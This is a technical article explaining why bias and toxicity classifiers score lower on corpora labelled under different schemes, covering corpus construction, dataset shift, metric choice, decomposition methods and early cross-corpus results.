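# Why bias and toxicity classifiers lose accuracy on text labelled under a different scheme

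## What these classifiers learn and how their training corpora are made

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Moderators use classifiers to find abusive comments, media researchers to find slanted wording in news articles, and medical researchers to find judgemental language in patients' records. Developers train a classifier on part of a corpus, a collection of texts that people have labelled, and test it on the rest. The score on this test, the in-corpus score, is often high. The cross-corpus score, from testing the same classifier on texts that other people collected and labelled by different rules, is often much lower. The drop comes partly from differences in the texts and partly from differences in the labels, and both depend on how people build the corpora.

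### Toxicity, biased wording and valence

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic remark as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would drive somebody out of a conversation. "You suck" is toxic by this definition, but on its own it is not hate speech, a narrower category limited to attacks on people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity.

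A detector of biased language flags wording that slants a report. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Fox News sentence in which the politician Paul Ryan faces "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". A plainer sentence about the same debate could say only that Biden smiled and interrupted.

*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) sorts passages from hospital notes by valence, the positive, negative or neutral feeling that a text conveys. Its labels are stigmatizing, privileging and neutral. Under its labelling instructions, "noncompliant" is stigmatizing where it expresses a negative judgement of the patient, and "compliant" is privileging where the clinician means it as praise. Either word is neutral if it describes a relative or belongs to a standard template.

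For all three tasks, the classifier takes a text and returns a number for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic or biased. Training adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the gap between these numbers and the labels. A common measure of the gap is the cross-entropy, H(y, ŷ) = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, where yᵢ is the label for category i and ŷᵢ is the classifier's number for it. This formula does not include the written definition of toxicity or bias, so the classifier learns whatever patterns in the texts best predict the labels. If the annotators read the definition in an unusual way, the classifier will reproduce their reading.

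### From raw text to a test score

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a corpus of personal attacks drawn from 63 million comments that editors posted on Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. Annotators found attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. In the combined corpus, 11.7% of comments are attacks, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample, and over 97% of those attacks come from the blocked users' comments.

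Because the categories are rare, most corpus builders turn to some enrichment of this kind. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that researchers commonly gathered posts by keyword, hashtag or account. Twitter was the main source, and English was by far the most common language.

The guideline comes next, and contains the definitions and instructions that annotators work from. Wulczyn and colleagues asked whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and offered answers such as an attack on the recipient ("you suck") or on a third party ("Bob sucks"). They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it selects for a question that crowd workers interpret alike. Their agreement doesn't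 show that they interpret it the way Wikipedia's administrators interpret the site's own policy.

The annotators came from Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each had to pass a ten-question test and answer further test questions throughout the work. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% lost access to the job, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. Because the researchers wrote the test, the filter also favoured workers who shared their idea of an attack. Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), in line with similar studies.

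Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people judge each comment, then compared two ways of turning those judgments into a training label. Under the majority rule, a comment that seven of ten workers call an attack is labelled an attack. The other method keeps the proportion, so the same comment gets a label of 0.7. Models trained on proportions were better at predicting even the majority verdict. For the best type of model, the ROC AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless comment) rose from 0.959 to 0.966.

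The rule for merging annotators' votes can greatly change how much of a corpus is labelled hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had at least three people code each of some 25,000 tweets. By majority vote, 5% of the tweets were hate speech; under a unanimity rule, 1.3% would have been. A corpus's labelling scheme consists of its label set, its guideline and its rule for merging votes.

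Last, Wulczyn and colleagues divided the labelled comments at random, three parts for training, one for tuning the models and one for testing. Testing on a random share of the comments can expose a classifier that has only memorised its training examples. It can't expose problems introduced when the comments were chosen and labelled, because the test comments come from the same blocked users and were labelled by the same workers answering the same question. The human baseline in *Ex Machina* has this limit too. The classifier predicted the workers' judgements about as well as three pooled workers could, but both were scored against the votes of other workers on the same job.

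Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, explain that the usual test assumes training, test and future texts all come from one distribution. If the builders of a corpus over-sampled slurs, a classifier that treats every slur as hate scores higher on both the training and test sets.

Annotators' errors enter the test set in the same way. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a check of labels in HateXplain, a widely used corpus of social media posts. A new classifier's predictions differed from the official labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers with a background in the field reviewed those posts. They judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. The researchers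 reviewed only posts that their own model had been marked wrong on, so the error rate among the remaining posts is unknown. But those 335 alone make up about one in six test posts, enough to distort a comparison between two classifiers whose scores differ by a few points.

### The corpora that recur

Research on the cross-corpus drop often uses the same few corpora. For one of them, Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had reported as hate speech. They told annotators that an offensive word alone does not make a tweet hateful, and the annotators labelled 76% of the tweets as offensive but not hateful.

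Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) created HatEval for a competition, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. It covers only hate against women and immigrants. They collected tweets by searching for keywords, monitoring the accounts of likely victims and downloading the histories of known haters.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three annotators labelled each post, named the group under attack and marked the words that justified their decision. The researchers left out of their analysis the 919 posts that received three different labels, which removed some of the hardest cases from both training and testing.

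Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released a second Wikipedia corpus in 2018 for a public competition. Its labels are toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues published, is much larger. It contains comments from English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and about 8% of the comments count as toxic.

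BABE and BASIL are corpora of news labelled for bias. BABE, described in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022), contains sentences on controversial topics from 14 US outlets, labelled for whether their choice of words is biased. The annotators, whom the paper calls experts, were master's students with at least six months' experience of the subject. BASIL, by Fan and colleagues, contains 100 sets of three articles, with each set covering the same event in Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Its annotators marked lexical bias, which lies in the wording, and informational bias, which lies in facts that a writer includes to sway the reader, however neutral the wording. Informational bias accounts for 72% of the 1,727 marked passages.

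| Corpus | Texts | Labels | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 24,802 tweets | hate speech, offensive, neither | three or more crowd workers |
| HatEval | 19,600 English and Spanish tweets | hateful towards women or immigrants, or not | crowd workers plus two experts |
| HateXplain | 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts | hate, offensive, normal | three crowd workers |
| Wikipedia attacks | 115,737 discussion comments | attack, no attack | ten or more crowd workers |
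| Civil Comments | 1.8 million news-site comments | proportion of raters who find it toxic | usually up to ten crowd workers |
| BABE | 3,700 news sentences | biased, non-biased | five or eight trained students |
| BASIL | 300 news articles | passages with lexical or informational bias | two annotators, who settle differences by discussion |
| Landi (obstetric notes) | 1,015 passages | stigmatizing, privileging, neutral | three clinicians |

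"You suck" is labelled an attack in the Wikipedia corpus and is very probably toxic under the rules of Civil Comments. It is at most offensive under the definitions of Davidson and colleagues, and it belongs with the harmless tweets in HatEval unless it expresses hatred of women or immigrants.

### Three kinds of shift

The source corpus, on which a developer trains the classifier, has a joint distribution P(X, Y) of texts X and labels Y. The target corpus, to which somebody later applies the classifier, has a different one. The joint distribution can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and each kind of shift that statisticians have named changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor unchanged.

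In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), differs between the corpora, but the same text would get the same label in both, so P(Y|X) is unchanged. Asking the same workers the Wikipedia question about comments from a gaming forum would come close to this.

In concept shift, the same text would get a different label, so P(Y|X) changes. The strict definition also requires P(X) to stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspapers whose articles may be identical, but where each newspaper is based determines whether an article is local or world news.

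In label shift, the proportion of positive examples, P(Y), changes while the distribution of examples within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms remain the same.

HatEval shows how corpus builders create label shift on purpose. About 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues annotated were hateful, but they raised the proportion to about 42% in the released data. Suppose a classifier trained on the released data gives a borderline tweet a calibrated probability of 0.50 of being hateful. If hateful tweets look the same in both pools, and harmless ones do too, Bayes' rule puts the probability for that tweet at about 0.13 in the original pool. The annotators' judgments are the same, but a smaller share of the tweets that the classifier can't distinguish from this one are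 hateful. P(Y|X) therefore changes under label shift too, which makes label shift easy to mistake for concept shift if one looks only at a classifier's errors.

Corpora seldom isolate one kind of shift. HateXplain has a single guideline, but 8% of its Twitter posts are hateful against 47% of its Gab posts, so both the texts and the proportions differ between the platforms. BABE provides a nearly pure case of concept shift. Spinde and colleagues had their trained students relabel 1,700 sentences that crowd workers had already judged. The crowd workers had marked 59.88% as biased, and the students marked 43.88%. The sentences and general instructions were the same, but the annotators and their training differed, so labels can mean different things in two corpora even when the written definition is identical.

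Davidson's tweets and HatEval were collected with different search terms. HatEval also counts hate against only two target groups, and about 42% of its examples are labelled as hate, compared with 5% of Davidson's. When a classifier's score drops between the two corpora, the drop alone does not show which of these differences caused it.

### Perspective API

This matters in practice when a whole field relies on one classifier. Since 2017 Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free online service that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it. It serves as a baseline for other classifiers in 83 of them, helps evaluate language models in 61, measures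 online discussion in 50, and filters training text for language models in 29.

Hartmann and colleagues first object that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity does not match its annotation scheme. Under the definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave the discussion. The annotation scheme required only one of these conditions, so a crude joke that drives nobody away could be labelled toxic without meeting the public definition. Many researchers also used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference. Checks against other corpora did not necessarily expose the problem, because corpora with toxicity labels often use a scheme derived from the same one. For example, Borkan and colleagues gave the raters of Civil Comments Perspective's published guidelines. Agreement with such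 a corpus shows that Perspective follows the scheme, but not whether the scheme measures toxicity well.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that scores for a method only a few months old had already changed dramatically, with no announcement. Hartmann and colleagues cite the same paper for the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. On rescoring, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts. The ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a large benchmark suite, also changed. Because the labels changed for identical texts, this was concept shift in the classifier itself, and a reader comparing papers from different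 years had no way to detect it.

Some developers used Perspective both to remove flagged text from their training data and to grade the finished model, which makes its errors more dangerous. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, the model sees less of that dialect in training, and the final grade cannot show the loss. The position paper *Bye Bye Perspective API* concedes that Perspective's faults are easier to find because Jigsaw published far more about it than closed competitors did about their tools. The paper also notes that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models in realistic tests, although it did poorly in absolute terms.

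Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason. After that date, nobody can check an old Perspective score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They recorded the time of each query because Perspective does not expose a version number, and they recommend using the archive only for comparison with past results. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions and so keeps Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. Newer guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy, take the definition as part of their input, so whoever writes the prompt chooses it.

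## Measuring the drop and separating its causes

To measure the drop, researchers usually train a classifier on each of several corpora and test every classifier on every corpus. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training corpus and a column for each test corpus, so in-corpus scores lie on the diagonal. Most papers report the drop along a row, as a classifier's in-corpus score minus its score on another corpus. Reading down a column compares classifiers trained on different corpora on the same test texts, and often gives a different estimate of the drop.

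### Choosing the reference score

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, explain the difference with three imaginary corpora, A, B and C.

| Source to target | Source in-corpus score | Cross-corpus score | Target in-corpus score | Drop from source score | Drop from target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
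| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The classifier trained on A scores 90 on A but 75 on both B and C. A classifier trained on B would score 80 on B, so only 5 of the 15 points lost there come from training on A instead of B. The other 10 reflect B being harder than A. On C, the classifier trained on A scores 5 points higher than one trained on C, which reaches only 70. The classifier trained on C gains 15 points when tested on A, but its score of 85 is still 5 points below that of the classifier trained on A.

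The drop from the source score always equals the drop from the target score plus the gap between the two in-corpus scores. Calderon and colleagues measured these quantities over more than 14,000 pairings of source and target data in seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the in-corpus gap accounted for 27% to 96% of the variation in the drop from the source score, depending on the task. They recommend reporting both drops, or the drop from the target score if only one is available. None of their tasks was toxicity detection, and the two closest, both sentiment tasks, had the lowest shares, 34% and 27%. A harder target could therefore explain a large drop between toxicity corpora, but this shouldn't be assumed without measuring it.

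The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) makes the same argument with photographs of wheat fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder for any model to detect. A model trained in Europe may do badly in North America for that reason alone. The ideal reference is a model trained on as much target data as the original model had source data, but *WILDS* could not train one for any of its ten datasets. Where possible, it replaced part of the training data with target data, kept the total size constant, and tested on the target. This mixed reference needs less target data, but its accuracy can be too low because one model has to fit both distributions.

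Size matters for text corpora too. Civil Comments is hundreds of times larger than BABE, so a fair comparison would train on samples of equal size from each.

Even with equal samples, a classifier trained on the target corpus learns that corpus's shortcuts, such as treating every slur as hate. Measuring the drop from its in-corpus score then penalises an outside classifier for not making the same mistake. That score shows how well a classifier can match the corpus's labels, which may be better than it could detect hate.

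### What the scores count

Once the user has set a threshold, every test text is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) or a true negative (TN). The common measures combine the counts of these four outcomes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sorts 22 measures by whether they change when only the share of positive examples changes. The last column of the table below follows that analysis, and for macro-F1 it follows *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024).

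| Measure | Definition | Changes with the share of positives? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | no |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | no |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | yes |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | yes |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores of all classes | yes |
| ROC AUC | area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, over all thresholds | no |

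Researchers often choose macro-F1 because their classes differ in size and they want a score that treats them equally. As Opitz points out, it gives each class equal weight in the average, but each class's F1 still depends on how common the other classes are. Some papers use the name for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions, so anyone comparing papers has to check which version each one used.

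### The same classifier on a rarer class

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on two corpora of 1,000 texts each. One corpus is 40% toxic, close to the share of hate speech in HatEval, and the other is 5% toxic, close to the share in Davidson's tweets.

| | 40% toxic | 5% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 320 | 40 |
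| False negatives | 80 | 10 |
| False positives | 60 | 95 |
| True negatives | 540 | 855 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.90 |

F1 falls by almost half, and accuracy rises, although the classifier treats toxic and harmless texts as before. If t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of positives, then F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π)/π). As π shrinks, the last term in the denominator grows and F1 falls, because there are more harmless texts to flag wrongly for each toxic one. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) derives the same fall and argues for ROC AUC as the more consistent measure. The AUC is the same in both columns because it depends only on how the classifier scores toxic texts relative to harmless ones.

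A classifier with a high AUC can still fail in practice. In the second corpus, 70% of the texts this classifier flags for a moderator are harmless. Precision is therefore the better measure of whether the classifier is usable, although AUC is better for judging whether it has changed.

Two simple methods remove the effect of the share of positives from a comparison. Opitz describes prevalence calibration, which reweights the test examples so that every class has the same total weight. In the example above, this gives an F1 of 0.84 on both corpora, so the drop disappears. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a protocol that draws many test samples with fixed shares of positives, for example from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. Comparing two corpora at the same share shows whether a gap remains. The grid includes shares that some researchers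 consider implausible, but this matters little for diagnosis.

Both corrections assume pure label shift, but in real corpora the false positive rate usually changes too. People who build a corpus by searching for slurs also collect harmless posts that contain slurs, and a classifier will flag these more often than ordinary conversation. Reweighting can't correct for this, so any drop that remains afterward has a cause other than the change in class proportions.

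Rare classes also make the scores less certain. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that errors from small test sets can be significant when the classes are very unequal in size. With only 50 toxic texts in the test set, a measured recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A classifier can rank the texts of a new corpus correctly and still fail because its threshold no longer separates toxic texts from harmless ones. Suppose it scores every toxic text between 0.30 and 0.45 and every harmless text below 0.20. Its AUC is 1, but with the usual threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and its F1 is 0. Baygin and colleagues show a milder version of this problem with three sets of predicted probabilities that all have an AUC of 0.825, although one set is far too moderate and another far too extreme.

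The best threshold also depends on the share of positives. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the true positive rate in the example from 80% to 60% and the false positive rate from 10% to 3%. F1 then rises from 0.43 to 0.55 on the corpus with 5% toxic texts but falls from 0.82 to 0.73 on the corpus with 40%.

A researcher can check whether the threshold is causing the drop by choosing a new one on a small labelled sample from the target corpus and testing the classifier on the rest. If most of the drop disappears, the classifier needs a new threshold, not retraining. The sample has to be separate from the test texts because choosing the threshold on those texts would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

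### Points and percentages

A fall in F1 from 0.80 to 0.60 is a drop of 20 points, or a relative drop of 25%. A relative drop should be the difference between the two scores divided by the starting score. For the shift from A to B above, the relative drop is 15/90, or 17%, from the source score and 5/80, or 6%, from the target score. The target-trained classifier is the fairer reference, so the better default is (target in-corpus score − cross-corpus score) / target in-corpus score.

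Percentage drops also treat zero as the bottom of the scale, which is misleading for most of these measures. A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.70 is a relative drop of 22%, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so the classifier has lost half of its advantage over guessing. For F1, the baseline depends on the share of positive texts, π. A program that flags every text has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.57 when 40% of texts are positive and 0.10 when 5% are. A classifier with an F1 of 0.57 is therefore no better than that program on the first corpus, but much better on the second.

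### Splitting the drop into text and label effects

Even after a comparison against a fair reference and at equal shares of positives, the remaining drop could come from new texts or from new labelling rules. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to divide the drop between these two causes. Let P be the source distribution and Q the target distribution, and let the loss be a penalty for each prediction, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. R_P(x) is the classifier's expected loss on text x under the source labels, and R_Q(x) is its expected loss on the same text under the target labels. The change in loss is E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P], where E_Q and E_P are averages over texts drawn from Q and P.

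One would like to change the texts while keeping the labels, and then change the labels while keeping the texts. The data allow this only where the corpora overlap, because nobody knows what the source annotators would have made of a kind of text they never saw. The method therefore goes through S, a distribution over texts that are common in both corpora. Adding and subtracting E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] gives

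E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

An invented example illustrates each part. Half of the source corpus is polite discussion, where the classifier errs 2% of the time, and half is personal insults, where it errs 10% of the time. The target corpus is half personal insults, which are the shared texts, and half coded slurs that never occur in the source. The target annotators count only attacks on groups as hate, so the classifier's error on personal insults rises to 60%. Its error on the coded slurs is 30%. Its overall error is therefore 6% on the source and 45% on the target.

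| Part | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | shared texts are harder than the average source text | 10 − 6 = +4 points |
| E_S[R_Q − R_P] | labels differ on the shared texts | 60 − 10 = +50 points |
| E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | target texts are harder than the shared texts | 45 − 60 = −15 points |

The parts add up to the full 39 points, and one of them is negative because the coded slurs cause fewer errors than the relabelled insults. Each part has a different remedy. If the shared texts are hard, the developer can give similar source texts more weight in training, as Cai and colleagues suggest. If the labels differ, the developer may need new labels from the target or information that the classifier lacks. If the unfamiliar target texts cause the errors, the developer should collect more of them.

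To estimate the parts, the researcher trains a second classifier on equal numbers of texts from each corpus to predict which corpus a text came from. Let d(x) be the probability it assigns to text x having come from the target. The researcher weights each source text by d(x) and each target text by 1 − d(x), so texts that could have come from either corpus count most. The weighted average loss estimates E_S[R_P] on the source texts and E_S[R_Q] on the target texts. This requires some labelled target texts, but far fewer than training a new classifier would.

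Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that used census data to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs. The model's accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to differences in how people's features related to employment, and about 2 points to differences in population. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the features. When they trained a new model on West Virginia data with education included, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

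The definition of employment was the same throughout that experiment. The middle part of the decomposition was large because the model's inputs left out something that differed between the states. For text, the missing information might be the thread a comment replied to, or whether the writer belongs to the group that a slur names. A large middle part therefore does not prove that two sets of annotators followed different rules. It also includes the effect of label shift, which changes P(Y|X) without any change in judgment, so the researcher should equalise the shares of positives before decomposing the drop.

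The result also depends on how the model represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues tested a method that trains a network to represent source and target satellite images similarly. The part of the drop due to different inputs shrank from about 7.4 to 1.7 points, but the middle part grew from zero to 5.3 because images that the network now represented similarly needed different labels.

The decomposition works only for losses that are averaged over individual examples. It can split a rise in error rate or cross-entropy, but not a fall in F1, the metric most toxicity papers report.

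### Corpora with few texts in common

The method also needs enough shared texts. These can be scarce, because a program can often tell tweets from Wikipedia comments by their length, hashtags and topics alone. If d(x) is 0.001 for 10,000 source texts and 0.5 for another 20, those 20 carry half the total weight, and the estimate of E_S[R_P] largely depends on them. The decomposition is invalid if no texts overlap.

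Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the problem is not only a shortage of data. The usual definition of concept shift compares the two labels of the same input, so it has no fixed value on inputs that only one corpus contains. They propose comparing similar inputs instead. An optimal transport algorithm matches inputs across the two corpora to minimize the total distance between them plus a small penalty that makes the matching unique. This minimum total is the covariate shift, and the average difference between the labels of matched inputs is the concept shift. Distances between samples come out too large when each input has many features, so the covariate estimate subtracts the distance between random halves of the same corpus.

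They use these quantities to derive an upper bound on the target error, which is the source error plus a constant times the covariate shift plus another constant times the concept shift. The constants depend on how sharply the classifier's output and the loss can change. In tests on enzyme data and coloured digits, the bound followed the actual error well. On PACS, a set of photographs and drawings of objects, it was looser but moved in the same direction as the error.

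Although this measure of concept shift is always defined, it would be hard to interpret for toxicity corpora because it does not isolate a change of definition. Matched texts are similar at best, and two similar texts can deserve different labels under the same rule. The difference in the share of positives also sets a minimum for the estimate. If 42% of one corpus and 5% of another are labelled hate speech, at least 37% of the matching must join texts with different labels, whatever the reason for the difference. Noisy labels can raise the estimate further, and annotators often disagree about toxicity.

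Neither paper tested its method on text. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) did test a simpler method on text in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, splitting the drop into a part due to changed inputs (covariate shift) and a part due to changed outcomes. They fine-tuned a language model on Civil Comments, and its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women than on the rest. However, a statistical test found a subgroup with a drop of more than 5 points due to covariate shift, where the comments dealt more with politics, race and identity. The test for changed outcomes was not significant (p = 0.83). This is unsurprising because all the comments came from one corpus with one labelling scheme, so the study does not show whether the method can detect a change of scheme. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) traces concept shift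 to particular features in tabular data and leaves other kinds of data to future work.

### Two controlled designs

A researcher who can pay for new labels does not have to infer the causes from two finished corpora.

In one design, annotators label the same texts under two guidelines with different definitions, and the researcher trains a classifier on one set of labels and tests it on the other. The distribution of texts, P(X), is identical, so any drop comes from the labels. The MUDD experiment varies definitions in this way. Comparing the two sets of labels also shows, before any training, how often a classifier that reproduced one set perfectly would disagree with the other. When students relabelled the crowd workers' sentences for BABE, the share marked as biased fell by 16 percentage points, so a classifier that reproduced the crowd workers' labels perfectly would disagree with the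 students on at least 16% of the sentences.

Both groups of annotators in BABE used the same definition, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of changing it. To do that, researchers should assign annotators to guidelines at random. Some annotators should also label the same texts twice under one guideline, since people sometimes change their minds even when the rules don't change.

The other design holds the labelling scheme fixed and changes the texts. The same annotators label texts from two sources under one guideline, ideally with the texts shuffled together so that the annotators' standards can't drift between batches. A comparison of clinical notes across specialties can follow this design if one team labels all the notes. HateXplain nearly follows it with posts from Twitter and Gab, but hateful posts are far more common on Gab, so the comparison needs the correction for label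 shift. *WILDS* shows that the reference score matters here too. Its toxicity model had an average accuracy of 92.2% on Civil Comments and 56.0% on the worst-scoring subgroup of comments, but the subgroup may be harder for any model, which would explain part of the gap.

Researchers can combine the designs by relabelling only a sample of the target texts under the source guideline. This gives a direct estimate of E_Q[R_P], the loss on target texts under source labels, which the two existing corpora alone cannot provide. The change in loss is then the sum of (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]), due to the change in texts, and (E_Q[R_Q] − E_Q[R_P]), due to the change in labels, even if the corpora have no texts in common. With 500 relabelled texts and an error rate near 30%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to divide a 20-point drop between the two causes.

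## How far toxicity and hate speech classifiers fall between corpora

New labels cost money, so most researchers who measure the drop in accuracy use existing labelled corpora. To make the labels comparable, they reduce each corpus's label set to two classes, such as hateful and not hateful. The models in the first such experiments are now outdated, but newer models still show the drop.

### The first measurements, 2018 and 2019

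Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, on each of nine English corpora. F1 often fell by more than half when a classifier was tested on a different corpus, and more training data did not make up for the mismatch. On Fox News comments, a classifier trained on about 1,200 comments from the same corpus had an F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.13 for one trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments.

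Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, retrained published hate speech models on each of four corpora. All the model types did about equally well on the corpus they were trained on and poorly on the others. One model had a reported F1 of 0.93 on 16,914 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled racist, sexist or neither, but scored 0.33 and 0.47 on two other sets of tweets.

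Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the exercise with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They used the Waseem and Davidson corpora and added two more: Founta, with about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and OLID, with 14,100 tweets labelled offensive or not. They counted every kind of abuse as positive. The table gives macro-F1, with in-corpus scores in bold.

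| Trained on (share positive) | Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem (26%) | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson (77%) | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta (32%) | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID (33%) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

Classifiers trained on one corpus and tested on another scored 2 to 41 points lower than classifiers trained on the test corpus. The smallest drop was for training on OLID and testing on Founta, and the largest was for training on Waseem and testing on Davidson. The OLID classifier scored 14 points higher on Founta than on OLID, which suggests that Founta is the easier corpus. Swamy and colleagues attribute the good transfer between these two corpora to shared content, because searching Founta for the terms used to collect OLID gives about 6,600 hits. This is weak evidence, since Founta is fifteen times that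 size.

### Inflated in-corpus scores

Part of the early drop came from starting scores that were too high. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two neural models with reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on the Waseem corpus. The first model learned its word representations from the whole corpus, including the test tweets and their labels. For the second, the hateful tweets were tripled before the corpus was split, so copies of one tweet could land in both the training and test sets.

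After Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes, macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.73 for the first model and from 0.94 to 0.80 for the second. On HatEval both models scored about 0.47. Roughly 20 and 15 points of the total fall therefore had nothing to do with the new corpus. (The comparison is rough because the Waseem scores average three classes and the HatEval scores two.)

Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the corpus, so a model could score well by recognising how they wrote. When Arango and colleagues split the corpus so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, macro-F1 fell to 0.44 and 0.35, lower than on HatEval. The labelling scheme had not changed, so a change of users alone can lower a classifier's score as much as a change of corpus.

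They then tried to fix this by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's corpus. F1 for the hateful class on HatEval rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one model and 0.62 for the other, but these scores overstate the improvement. Because 42% of HatEval's tweets are hateful, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.59. The second model had moved towards doing that. It caught 87% of the hateful tweets, up from 13%, but fewer than half of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Macro-F1 rose only to 0.52 and 0.54.

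### Broad labels and narrow ones

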